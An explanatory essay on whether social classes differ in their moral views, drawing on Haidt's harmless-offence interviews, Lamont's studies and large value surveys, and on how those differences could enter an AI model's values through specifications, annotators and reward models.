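# Class and Occupational Differences in Moral Views and the Specification of AI Values

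## Class, moral values and how an AI's values are specified

Psychologists and sociologists have long asked whether people in different social classes hold different moral views, such as where they draw the line between moral and private matters and how much weight they give to authority, personal freedom, fairness and results. The question became practical when companies began to write specifications, documents that set out how their AI models should behave and which values they should follow. The people who choose those values have their own class backgrounds, reflected in their education, jobs and income. If classes differ morally and members of one class make most of the choices, a model used by people of all classes may reflect the priorities of that one class.

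*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993), an interview study in Brazil and the United States, includes a story on which classes tend to disagree. A car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family has heard that dog meat tastes good, so they cook the dog and eat it for dinner. The story is an example of a harmless offence, an act that disgusts people or shows disrespect but injures nobody.

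Suppose a user tells a chatbot this story and asks whether the family did wrong. The chatbot could reply that nobody got hurt and the family may eat what it likes, that the family did wrong because a pet is not meat, or that customs differ. The last reply is not quite neutral. In *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, the dissertation from the same project, Haidt (1992) counted people as moralizing an act if they thought both that others may stop or punish it and that it is wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom. Wearing jeans to a school that requires a uniform normally fails the second test, because the same jeans would be fine at another school. A chatbot that says "customs differ" puts eating the dog in the same category as wearing the jeans, and people who moralize eating the dog would say the chatbot has answered the question wrongly.

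### Four measures of class

Researchers usually measure class by a person's highest qualification, income (personal or household), occupation, or self-placed rank. Many measure self-placed rank with a drawing of a ten-rung ladder. In SPARQtools' *MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status Adult Version* (2022), the people at the top have the most money, the most education and the most respected jobs, while those at the bottom have the least money, the least education, and the least respected jobs or no job. Respondents mark the rung where they think they stand, and decide for themselves how to weigh money against schooling. In *What Does the MacArthur Scale of Subjective Social Status Measure?*, Galvan, Payne and colleagues (2023) describe the ladder as the most widely used tool of its kind but find it unclear exactly what it captures. It does track the other measures to some extent. In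 *Higher self-assessed subjective social status is associated with worse perception*, self-placed rank rose with income and education.

A person can rank high on one measure of class and low on another. American colleges paid part-time lecturers an average of $4,093 for a standard course in 2024–25, according to a survey by the American Association of University Professors, the *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026). A lecturer who taught eight such courses in a year would have earned about $32,700, quite possibly with no pension contribution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* gives a high school diploma and an apprenticeship, usually of four or five years, as the normal way to become an electrician. It puts electricians' median pay at $63,190 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, and reports that a tenth of electricians earned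 more than $108,510.

The lecturer ranks well above the electrician by education but well below by income. The lecturer belongs to the professional class by occupation, which means people whose work normally requires a university degree and allows personal judgment, such as engineers, lawyers, academics and managers. We don't know where either of them would place themselves on the ladder. Many studies combine education, income and occupation into a single ranking, socioeconomic status (SES), which might well place both of them near the middle and so hide these differences.

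The class people say they belong to also does not follow their occupation. *The psychology of social class* (Manstead, 2018) reports that around 60% of Britons describe themselves as working class, and that this share hardly changed over 33 years while traditional working-class occupations declined steeply.

The choice of measure for socioeconomic status (SES) can reverse a result. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, gives the 2016 American presidential election as an example. People with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, and people with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton, so the claim that "higher-status" voters preferred Trump holds for income but not for education. Antonoplis also reviewed 152 psychology articles from 2000 to 2019 and counted 147 different procedures for measuring SES. About four in five of the articles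 did not define SES.

### Ways of measuring moral views

Moral views are no easier to pin down. Research on class relies mainly on four approaches, and they record rather different things.

Haidt and colleagues summarize the anthropologist Richard Shweder's distinction between three "ethics", or ways of thinking and talking about right and wrong. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and wrongs are harms, injustices and violations of rights. In the ethics of community, a person has a role in a larger group, such as a family or a nation, and does wrong by failing in duty, respect or obedience. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure, and an act can be wrong because it degrades the person who does it, even if it harms nobody else. Critics of the family that ate its pet could draw on any of these: the children might fall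 ill, a household owes its pet better treatment, or eating it is vile. Researchers interview people and sort each reason they give under one of the ethics, and the same person can use all three.

Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns more finely, into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and uses a questionnaire instead of an interview. In the Polish version, described in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, respondents rate 30 items from 1 to 6. For half the items, they rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral decisions, and for the other half, how much they agree with an opinion. One of the purity opinions is that people should not "do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed", which is roughly the issue in the dog story, stated as a general rule. A person's score for each foundation is the average of their ratings on its items.

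The five scores probably don't correspond to five distinct concerns. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers from 11,496 people and found that the five-part model fitted them poorly. A model with seven foundations, which separated loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country, fitted better. A later version of the questionnaire also splits fairness into equal treatment and reward in proportion to contribution. A difference between two classes in "loyalty" might therefore lie entirely in patriotism, and two classes with the same "fairness" score might mean opposite things by the word.

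The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) lists ten basic values, which describe what people want in life, and arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. Openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, lies opposite conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence, the concern for other people's welfare. Nearly everyone cares about both security and independence, so researchers look at how each person ranks them. The European Social Survey (2023) bases its questions about values on this theory. A person's values don't settle how they judge other people's behaviour, since someone can prize tradition above almost everything and still think that their neighbours may eat what they like.

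The remaining approach uses dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a heavy man off a footbridge and into its path. Approving the push because it has the best overall results is a utilitarian judgment, and rejecting it because it breaks a moral rule, whatever the results, is a deontological one. These dilemmas test something different from the scenarios about dead pets, so two classes could disagree sharply about purity and still agree about the footbridge.

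### How values reach a model

A language model acquires its values in stages, and people make choices at every one of them.

Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The text is full of people praising and blaming one another, so the model learns to write similar judgments, although nobody designs this pretraining to teach morality. People's backgrounds affect pretraining through who writes the text that ends up online and what developers choose to filter out.

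OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but does not determine how to trade one value against another, so the company writes a specification instead of leaving the matter to a sufficiently intelligent model. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and dozens of people have contributed text. Staff from research, product, legal, policy and other departments give input, and the company also collects feedback from the public. These employees' backgrounds could matter most in the defaults, meaning what the model does when neither the user nor the business running the service has asked for anything in particular, as in the reply about the dog.

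Developers then have to turn the specification into instructions for annotators, the people they pay to write, rank or score model answers. The instructions usually include worked examples, and whoever picks the examples decides much of what counts as "harmful" or "respectful". When the instructions don't cover a case, annotators rely on their own sense of what is decent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the next steps for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. They wrote good answers, which the model learned to imitate, using about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked the model's alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. Such rankings are called preference data. Later pipelines are more elaborate but have the same parts.

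The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score, and in the usual formula the chance that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. If 70% of annotators prefer the reply that the dog is the family's own affair, that reply scores about 0.85 higher than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the main model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

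Training can make minority views rare in the model's replies. The permissive reply has the higher score, so with enough training the model may give it almost always, unless the developers take steps to preserve variety. The procedure is not designed to make the model give the disapproving reply 30% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues write that the method aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

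Developers now also hand much of this work to models. One model writes example answers for another, or compares two answers against the written rules, and its rating replaces an annotator's. This shifts influence from human raters to the people who write the rules. Earlier raters still have some influence, because annotators helped train the model that does the grading.

Reading a specification is a poor substitute for testing the model, because the finished model may not do what the specification says. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models fall short of its specification. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that don't produce right answers elsewhere.

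### What a group difference says about one person

Studies of class report differences between group averages, and these are easy to overinterpret. Researchers express the size of a difference as an effect size, commonly the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary. Large surveys can detect very small gaps, so a statistically significant difference may still be trivial.

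Suppose that scores on a moral questionnaire are normally distributed in each of two classes, with the same spread and with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart. The two distributions overlap by about 88%. A random person from the higher-scoring class will outscore a random person from the other class about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal. The difference is real, but it is too small to justify inferring an engineer's views on eating dogs from their degree.

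Teams are another matter. One random member of the higher-scoring class has a 62% chance of scoring above the other class's average. For the average of 40 random members, the chance is 97%. So a gap that says next to nothing about any single annotator could still show up quite reliably in the pooled rankings of a team the size of InstructGPT's. (This assumes that the 40 are a random draw from their class. People who apply for such work and pass a screening test are not, and the selection could widen the gap or close it.)

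### Four claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion that AI models reflect the moral views of the professional class combines four claims, and a person could accept some and reject the rest.

1. Classes differ in their moral views. Interviews, surveys and experiments can test this, provided that they state which measure of class they use and how large the gap is. They also have to separate class from age, religion and country.
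2. The people who specify AI values come mainly from one class. Here the evidence is about education, pay and jobs, and it may differ between the employees who write the rules and the annotators who apply them. An annotator with a master's degree and a low hourly wage looks a lot like the lecturer.
3. Specifications and models carry that class's priorities. This doesn't follow from who the authors are, since professionals may write rules that they would not choose for themselves, to satisfy the law, customers or the public. It could also be true with a perfect cross-section of society doing the ranking, if the pretraining text leaned towards educated opinion. Only a comparison of the texts and the models' answers with what each class believes can decide it.
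4. This is a fault. No survey can settle that. Haidt cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that the law has no business forbidding private acts merely because they are sinful. A reader who extends that thought to chatbots may be content with one that leaves the family to its dinner, whichever class the attitude came from. Someone who thinks that the family did wrong will want to know why the chatbot took the other side.

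## Interview studies of what each class treats as a moral matter

The dog story is one of five that Haidt and colleagues wrote to find out whether people condemn acts that hurt nobody. They presented the stories to people from two classes in each of three cities, so we can compare the gap between classes with the gap between cities. The class gap was much wider than the city gap among adults, but narrower among children.

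### Five stories and two questions

The team interviewed 360 people in Recife, in Brazil's poor north-east, in Porto Alegre, in the country's wealthier far south, and in Philadelphia. In each city, they interviewed 30 high-SES and 30 low-SES adults aged 19 to 26, and the same numbers of children aged 10 to 12. The high-SES adults were all university students, while the low-SES adults had several years less schooling. The high-SES children went to private schools and the low-SES children to public schools.

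In the other four stories, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags, a son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Only the adults heard the chicken story. For comparison, everyone also heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats with his hands.

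Interviewers asked six questions after each story. Four covered how wrong the act was, why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether seeing it would bother the respondent. The other two tested for moralizing. Respondents said whether the actor should be "stopped or punished in any way". They also heard about two foreign countries, one where people often did the same thing and one where they never did, and said whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad.

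The table shows the share of strict answers to the harmless stories, first for the low-SES group and then for the high-SES group.

| City | Adults: wrong everywhere | Adults: stop or punish | Children: wrong everywhere | Children: stop or punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% / 26% | 63% / 35% | 93% / 82% | 97% / 85% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% / 29% | 57% / 34% | 86% / 58% | 58% / 42% |
| Philadelphia | 63% / 14% | 63% / 19% | 72% / 25% | 69% / 34% |

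Averaged over the three cities, low-SES adults were 43 percentage points more likely than the students to call the acts wrong everywhere. With the two classes pooled, the cities differed by at most about 10 points. On whether the actor should be stopped or punished, the class gap was 32 points and the widest gap between cities was 8.

Among the children, country mattered more than class, unlike among the young adults from the same cities. The average class gap in how often children called the acts wrong everywhere was 29 points, while the gap between Recife and Philadelphia was 39 points. In Recife's high-SES groups, the private-school children called the acts wrong everywhere 82% of the time, compared with 26% for the university students. Growing up, going to university, or the selection of who gets to university could each produce a drop like that.

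Many of the students also objected to some of the acts. In Porto Alegre, 57% of the students thought that sex with a dead chicken was wrong everywhere, compared with 87% of the low-SES adults in each city. In Philadelphia, 57% of the students wanted someone to stop or punish the kissing siblings, although only 17% called the kissing wrong everywhere.

The figures on universal wrongness probably overstate how much the classes disagree about harmless acts. The students were also less likely to condemn a country where girls push boys off swings. Between 50% and 67% of them condemned it, compared with 83% to 87% of the low-SES adults, an average gap of 27 points. More than half of the 43-point gap on the harmless stories could therefore reflect a general reluctance to criticize foreign customs. Haidt and colleagues checked for this by scoring how differently each person judged the swing story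 and the harmless stories. The students still distinguished between them more, by about 15 points on a 100-point scale.

The question about stopping or punishing people gives clearer evidence. About nine in ten adults of each class wanted the girl on the swing stopped or punished, so a general unwillingness to interfere can't explain the 32-point gap on the harmless stories. In the school uniform story, 73% of low-SES adults favoured stopping or punishing the boy, compared with 46% of students, so part of the class difference may concern enforcing rules in general, whether or not breaking them is disgusting.

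The reasons people gave followed the same pattern. Autonomy, one of Shweder's three ethics, accounted for 59% of the Philadelphia students' reasons, compared with 16% of their low-SES neighbours'. Students in Brazil also relied more on autonomy than low-SES adults did. Low-SES adults more often appealed to duty, respect and patriotism, or restated the rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". Appeals to divinity were rare in both classes, at about 12% of reasons each, and mostly concerned the chicken. These interviews therefore don't suggest that low-SES adults are preoccupied with purity. Children in the two classes gave similar reasons.

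*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) later tested the stories on Delphi, an AI system that predicts moral judgments. The researchers expected Delphi to side with people who judge by autonomy and harm, but it called all five acts wrong. This is weaker evidence of a working-class outlook than it seems, because most of the Brazilian students also called the acts at least a little wrong, as did the Philadelphia students in 40% of cases. The students stood apart because they mostly did not call for punishment or condemn other countries, and Delphi's verdicts of "wrong" don't show whether it would have done either.

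### Class, race and university

In Philadelphia, all the high-SES participants were white and all the low-SES participants were black. The researchers recruited the high-SES students on the central walkway of the University of Pennsylvania, and the low-SES adults outside a McDonald's in a poor, mostly black neighbourhood nearby. The low-SES adults were mostly Baptists, while the students were evenly split among Jews, Protestants and Catholics. The 49-point gap between these groups on universal wrongness is the largest in the study, but because the groups also differed in race and religion, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to class.

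Porto Alegre offers a better comparison because everyone there was white and nearly everyone was Catholic, so race can't explain the gaps. The adult gaps were the smallest of the three cities but still large, at 35 points on universal wrongness and 23 on stopping or punishing. But recruitment might explain some of the difference. The students were classmates of the interviewers, and the low-SES adults were maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the homes of students who took part. These workers had good reason to sound respectable when a friend of their employer's family asked them whether incest deserves punishment. The low-SES adults in Recife came from a night-school class and didn't have this reason, yet they were at least as strict.

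The children's groups avoid the recruitment problem, since they all came from school classes. They also show that a class gap exists before anyone goes to university, though it was only 11 points in Recife, where almost every child condemned almost everything. The Philadelphia children did not all hear the same stories, because the school board refused to let the researchers read the kissing story to public-school children. Those children heard instead about a boy who makes himself vomit so that he can eat more sweets. Leaving both stories out of the analysis did not remove the class difference.

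A larger difficulty is that the "high SES" participants were students in their early twenties at three universities and had not yet worked as engineers, lawyers or managers. Haidt and colleagues concede that such students may be extreme examples of the ethics of autonomy, and they cite some evidence that moral views broaden after university. The interviews are therefore better evidence about students than about the professional class.

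### Did anyone get hurt?

The most persistent criticism of the word "harmless" is that low-SES adults may have seen victims where students saw none. If so, both classes could be applying the same rule against harm while disagreeing about whether anyone was harmed.

Haidt and colleagues checked whether perceived harm could explain the class gap. Low-SES adults mentioned some kind of harm in about 42% of their answers and students in about 35%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the team dropped every answer in which the person saw harm or said that the act wouldn't bother them, the average class gap in calling the acts universally wrong rose slightly, to 48 points.

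*Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited*, a philosophical critique, holds that this check fails because the interviewers asked whether anyone was "hurt", and people can harm a reputation or a community without hurting anybody in the ordinary sense. The swing story, which came first, would have encouraged respondents to read "hurt" as physical, and so would the separate question about being bothered. "Anyone" also suggests a person, so a respondent who thought the act harmed God or the social order might still have answered no. The critique also argues that offence can itself be a harm. The interviewers asked people to imagine watching the act, and those it upset may have counted themselves as victims.

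The answers suggest that the wording was less restrictive than this. Some people named victims who were not living individuals, such as the country or the flag in one story and the dead mother's spirit in another. Others may have had such victims in mind without mentioning them. The point about offence explains less of the class difference. The Philadelphia students said they would be bothered in 65% of cases, more often than low-SES adults in either Brazilian city, but they were the most permissive group. Even if being bothered counts as harm, the students expected to be bothered and still didn't condemn the act.

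If the class gap arose because people imagined victims, it should be smaller for stories in which few people saw any harm. In the kissing story, 59% of adults named a possible victim, counting the siblings themselves, compared with only 20% in the flag story. Yet the class gap in calling the act universally wrong was almost the same, at about 43 points for the kiss and 42 for the flag. It is hard to see how perceived harm could explain the whole gap, unless people were much less willing to mention harm they saw in the flag story.

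The critics' case is strongest for the sibling stories. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, studied a later and more explicit story in which a brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt had used the story to argue that people keep condemning an act after they run out of reasons. Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students to rate how believable the happy ending was on a scale from 0 to 100. The students' average rating was 25 for the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

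In a second study, an interviewer insisted to 28 students that no harm had occurred or would occur. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 eventually chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. All 21 still doubted that the siblings or those close to them would escape bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to argue as if there were no harm. An interviewer who calls an act harmless can apparently change what people are willing to say without changing what they believe.

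These were small groups of students of similar social class, and the 1993 interviewers did not argue with anyone. Still, the result is a reason not to take "nobody was hurt" at face value.

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators go further and argue that perceived harm underlies moral judgment in general. In their theory, called dyadic morality, people understand a wrong as one party harming another, and cultures differ over who can do harm and who can suffer it. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, found about nine meanings of "purity" in the research literature, from respect for God to not eating gross things. They conclude that researchers have used the word for whatever is left once obvious harm to another person is excluded. The five stories are open to a similar complaint, since the acts in the flag and chicken stories have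 little in common except that they are odd and do no obvious harm to another person.

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto replied on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They accept that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in Western cultures, and that people often imagine a victim when none is obvious. But they deny that all of morality reduces to harm. They argue that if one group sees harm in privately burning a flag and another does not, that difference still has to be explained. It can be hard to tell whether people condemn an act because they see harm in it or see harm in it because they already condemn it. In the interviews, for example, one child condemned the woman who cut up her flag and then suggested, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain.

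A related dispute over genetically modified food has not settled the matter. Inbar et al. (2016) compared absolute opponents of such food with other opponents and found that disgust had 2.7 times the weight of perceived risk in distinguishing the two groups. Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed the evidence and concluded that harm predicts moral judgments more directly than disgust does.

This dispute matters less to the question of class than its intensity suggests, because both sides can accept that the low-SES adults condemned more of these acts. They disagree about why, which affects what counts as a fair answer to the user with the dog story. If the user thinks the family damaged something real, such as its bond with its pets, a chatbot that replies "nobody got hurt" contradicts a factual belief. The same reply doesn't address the objection of a user who thinks the act is wrong whether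 or not it damages anything.

### Reflection and schooling

The students may have had more practice at setting aside their own society's rules to answer a hypothetical question. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, tested a similar idea on American adults recruited online. They measured reflection with three mathematical puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants then read several stories, including a version of the sibling kiss. They were asked to imagine a country where everyone had agreed that such behaviour was OK, and to say whether it would still be wrong for someone raised there.

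In the main sample of 572 people, 64% said the kiss would still be wrong. The wording differs from the 1993 version, but the figure is much closer to the 80% among low-SES Philadelphians than to the 17% among students at the university. The students may have been the unusual group, rather than the low-SES Philadelphians.

People who solved more puzzles were less likely to moralize the kiss or wearing pyjamas to work. They were just as likely as others to moralize selling fake concert tickets, which cheats real buyers. This fits the idea that reflection helps people separate harm from convention. But the correlation with the kiss was only about 0.17 in size, or 3% of the variation between people, so reflection alone could hardly explain the class gap.

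The same paper also reports how many years a separate group of 126 people had spent in school. Schooling had no correlation with moralizing the kiss, which is rough evidence against the 1993 result. A sample of 126 could miss a modest effect, and Haidt and colleagues had compared groups from far apart on the social scale, which makes differences look larger than they are across a whole population. Even so, a gap like the one in Philadelphia should have produced some correlation. The case for a class gap badly needs a replication that interviews both classes in several cities again, with the same recruitment in each.

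### What makes someone a good person

The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how classes differ in whom they admire. Stories about dogs and flags reveal little about this, though they can show which acts people condemn. For *Money, Morals, and Manners* (1992), Lamont interviewed 160 white, university-educated professionals, managers and businessmen, 40 each in and around Indianapolis, New York, Paris and Clermont-Ferrand, a provincial French city. For *The Dignity of Working Men* (2000), she interviewed about 150 men without university degrees, in manual and lower-level white-collar jobs, in the suburbs of New York and Paris. The Americans were black and white, and the men in France included North African immigrants.

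Lamont asked the men to describe the sorts of people they liked and disliked, or felt superior or inferior to, rather than having them rate a list of values. She worked out from their answers which standards they were using and sorted these into moral standards, such as honesty and hard work; socioeconomic standards, such as money and professional success; and cultural standards, such as education, taste and refinement.

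The upper-middle-class men in both countries cared about integrity. The Americans also gave more weight to success, and the French to cultivation and intellect. Many of the Americans treated success as a sign of character, and they admired colleagues who were friendly, flexible and good at avoiding conflict. Within the class, men in business leaned more towards money as a standard and men in teaching and cultural work leaned more towards cultivation, so the term "professional values" covers people who would not think much of each other.

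The working-class men were more likely to separate a person's worth from their income. They judged people by whether they worked hard, took responsibility, provided for their families and said what they meant. By these standards they could see themselves as equal or superior to richer men, whom many workers considered cold, snobbish or two-faced. A worker could see insincerity in the agreeable manner that a manager regards as a professional skill.

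The workers' moral views also differed by race and country. White American workers stressed self-discipline and often accused poor people and black people of lacking it. Black workers also valued hard work and responsibility but put more emphasis on generosity and solidarity, and many thought white people lacked these qualities. White French workers spoke more of solidarity and were less harsh towards the poor. They distinguished themselves most sharply from North African immigrants, whose culture they described as incompatible with their own.

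The professionals Lamont interviewed judged others constantly, although the harmless stories can give the impression that working-class people moralize and professionals don't. A lawyer who sees nothing wrong with the family's dinner may harshly judge a colleague who cuts corners. The two classes also had much in common, including respect for honesty and hard work. They differed most over what success proves about a person, a question that none of the five stories addresses.

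Lamont interviewed only men, and she interviewed the two classes in separate projects, so some differences between them may come from when or where the interviews took place. People also describe their standards differently depending on who is listening. A factory worker talking to a professor may dwell on the dignity of work because he suspects she doubts it. His answer is still informative because he chose the standard himself, which a questionnaire with fixed answers would not have allowed.

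We can't tell from either project how common these views are. Among the 30 low-SES adults in Philadelphia, 57% said eating the dog was wrong everywhere. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure for the group they came from could easily be 40% or 75%. The estimate is less reliable still because the 30 were recruited from people walking past a McDonald's.

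## Population surveys of values by education, income and occupation

Surveys of thousands of people give much more reliable figures than interviews with 30, although respondents choose from fixed answers and can rarely explain them. Most of the class gaps in these surveys are smaller than those in the 1993 interviews. They also change size, and sometimes direction, depending on whether researchers group people by education, income or job.

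### Working-class authoritarianism

In "Democracy and Working-Class Authoritarianism" (1959), the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that working-class people were left-wing on economic issues but not on most others. He said they wanted progressive taxes and stronger unions, but were more willing than the middle class to restrict immigration and the civil liberties of unpopular groups. Lipset attributed this intolerance to little schooling, little reading, insecurity and strict upbringing, which he thought left people impatient with complicated explanations. He was writing during the Cold War and wanted to explain why Communist parties did well among the poor.

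Authoritarianism here means a readiness to conform, to follow strong leaders and to punish people who break conventions. Researchers measure it by asking whether people agree with statements such as "People can be divided into two distinct classes: the weak and the strong".

Lipset's evidence covered only part of his thesis, mainly support for civil liberties and a multi-party system. Scheepers, Eisinga and van Snippenburg tested more of it in *Working-Class Authoritarianism*, using a 1985 Dutch survey. They scored ten occupational classes on authoritarianism, on support for economic equality, and on a conservatism scale that combined national pride, hostility to ethnic minorities and support for limits on civil liberties. Each scale had an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

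Lipset was roughly right about semi-skilled and unskilled manual workers. They scored 535 on equality, while the top tier of managers and professionals scored 443. On conservatism, the scores were 528 and 485. But skilled manual workers scored only 492 on authoritarianism, close to the top tier's 477. Farmers had the highest score, 547, though the survey included just 20 of them. Views on equality and views on liberties and minorities were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04.

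Dekker and Ester (1987) used a more detailed classification of jobs than earlier researchers and did not find the working class more authoritarian than other classes. Education seemed to matter most. In a newer German study, *Detecting Authoritarianism Efficiently*, education accounted for 9.4% of the variation in authoritarianism in a representative sample, compared with 4.5% for age and 4.0% for employment status. People who were unemployed or worked only a few hours a week were less authoritarian than full-time workers, which is hard to reconcile with Lipset's idea that insecurity is part of the cause.

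People's values vary with the class they say they belong to as well as with their occupation. Manstead describes a British analysis in which people who called themselves working class were more likely to hold authoritarian attitudes, and less likely to favour immigration, than people in the same occupational class who called themselves middle class. Outside management and the professions, those who called themselves working class were also less right-wing. This is the combination of attitudes Lipset described.

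### Education and income as separate predictors

Lipset treated poor schooling and poverty as parts of a single working-class situation, but researchers now usually separate them. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* sums up the standard finding that people with more education hold more progressive views on cultural questions, while people with higher incomes hold less progressive views on economic ones. A part-time lecturer with a doctorate and a low income should therefore be tolerant of other people's private lives and favour redistribution, while a well-paid electrician should be less inclined to either.

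The usual explanation for why people with high incomes tend to support redistribution less is self-interest, since they have more to lose from it. Thewissen and Rueda add the risk of losing income in future. They argue that people in routine jobs, which information technology can take over, have reason to want redistribution as insurance, even if they earn a decent wage now.

Education can predict economic views better than income does. *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior* (Trautmann, van de Kuilen and Zeckhauser, 2013) used a representative Dutch panel to compare six measures of status: wealth, income, type of job, permanent employment, supervising others, and having a degree. People with higher status on any of the six were less favourable to redistribution. Having a degree was the strongest predictor, accounting for 2.6% of the variation in support, compared with 1.7% for wealth, 0.6%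 for income and 0.2% for permanent employment. Graduates' higher incomes can't explain much of the effect of a degree, because income predicted so little.

The sociologist Herman van de Werfhorst (2019) reports in *Are universities left-wing bastions?* that graduates in 31 European Social Survey countries are less egalitarian than people with less education. More educated people tend to hold more liberal views on immigration but support reducing income differences less. One possible explanation for this lower support is that a degree indicates lifetime prospects better than current pay does.

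Income also has some connection with views on sexual morality. According to *Homopositivity Across Europe*, studies consistently find that people with more education are more accepting of homosexuality, and a smaller number of studies find the same for people with higher household incomes. Some of the income effect may be due to education, since graduates tend to earn more. Education seems to be the better predictor of cultural views, but income may still matter.

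### Wealth, degrees and cheating

Trautmann and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the upper classes behave less ethically, as some well-known laboratory studies had suggested. They had 337 panel members rate how far seven kinds of misconduct can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The table gives the high-status group's average rating minus the low-status group's. Positive numbers mean high-status people were more lenient, and asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

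| Measure of status | Political leaning of high-status group | Cheating on taxes | Committing adultery | Accepting bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | More conservative | +0.70* | +0.60* | +0.17 |
| Income | No clear difference | +0.06 | +0.47* | −0.09 |
| Academic or professional job | Less conservative | +0.12 | +0.59* | −0.19 |
| Permanent employment | More conservative | −0.67 | −0.43 | −0.77* |
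| Supervising others | More conservative | +0.04 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Degree | Less conservative | −0.12 | +0.65* | −0.14 |

Whether the upper class condones tax cheating depends on how class is defined. Wealthy people were more lenient than others, graduates were about as strict as everyone else, and people with permanent jobs were, if anything, stricter. Adultery is the only item on which several measures of class give the same result. Graduates and others differed by 0.65, about a third of a standard deviation, but the average rating was only 2.5, so most people in every group thought adultery was hard to justify.

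Some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers made 49 such comparisons, including those for a seventh measure, training in economics, and chance alone would make about half a dozen of them significant at the 10% level or close to it. But four were significant at the 1% level, where chance would normally produce none or one. These four linked wealth to views on tax cheating, permanent jobs to views on bribes, and both professional jobs and degrees to views on adultery.

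When the researchers combined the six measures into one score, nearly all of these differences disappeared. The only item on which high and low scorers still differed was false claims for social security, which high scorers were less willing to excuse. The two groups had similar average positions on a left-right scale, at 5.0 for high scorers and 5.3 for low scorers out of 10, but low scorers clustered in the middle while high scorers split into a liberal group and a conservative group with few people between them.

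The measures give different results because they pick out different people. Having a degree correlated at 0.54 with holding a professional job, but at only 0.30 with income and 0.06 with supervising others.

The panel also included a test with real money. A first player could trust a second player with a larger pot, which the second player could then split evenly or mostly keep. Of 470 people in the second role, 49% chose to keep most of it. No measure of status made a significant difference, and the largest gap was 5 percentage points. Trautmann and colleagues conclude that people bend the rules when they stand to gain. A wealthy antiques dealer has more to gain from cheating on taxes than a shop assistant does, and so may judge the offence more leniently. The survey can't show that people arrive at their ratings this way, but this account would explain why leniency varies by offence and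 not by class in general.

### Moral foundations

*An explanation of social conflict?* (Castilla-Estévez, 2025) provides the most comprehensive evidence on moral foundations. It pools studies covering about 285,000 people for education, 20,000 for income and 81,000 for self-rated socioeconomic status. The table gives the average correlation of each foundation with each measure. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for.

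| Foundation | Education | Income | Self-rated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fairness | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Loyalty | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Authority | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Purity | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

People with more education put slightly less weight on loyalty, authority and purity. People with higher incomes put slightly less weight on care and fairness, and slightly more on authority. A ranking that combines education and income would partly cancel out these differences.

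All the correlations are tiny. The largest, −0.09 between education and authority, accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Castilla-Estévez concludes that classes do not differ in moral outlook in any way that matters. That is clearly right for predicting what one person thinks, but teams can still differ. If half the population had a higher education, a correlation of this size would put the averages of the two halves about 0.18 standard deviations apart. The average of a random team of 40 from one half would then fall on the expected side of the other half's average about 87% of the time.

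The pooled figures may also be too low. Most participants ranged from lower-middle to upper-middle class, and few had very little schooling or a great deal of money. Leaving out the extremes shrinks a correlation, and Castilla-Estévez suggests that this may be why the purity result differs so much from that of the 1993 interviews.

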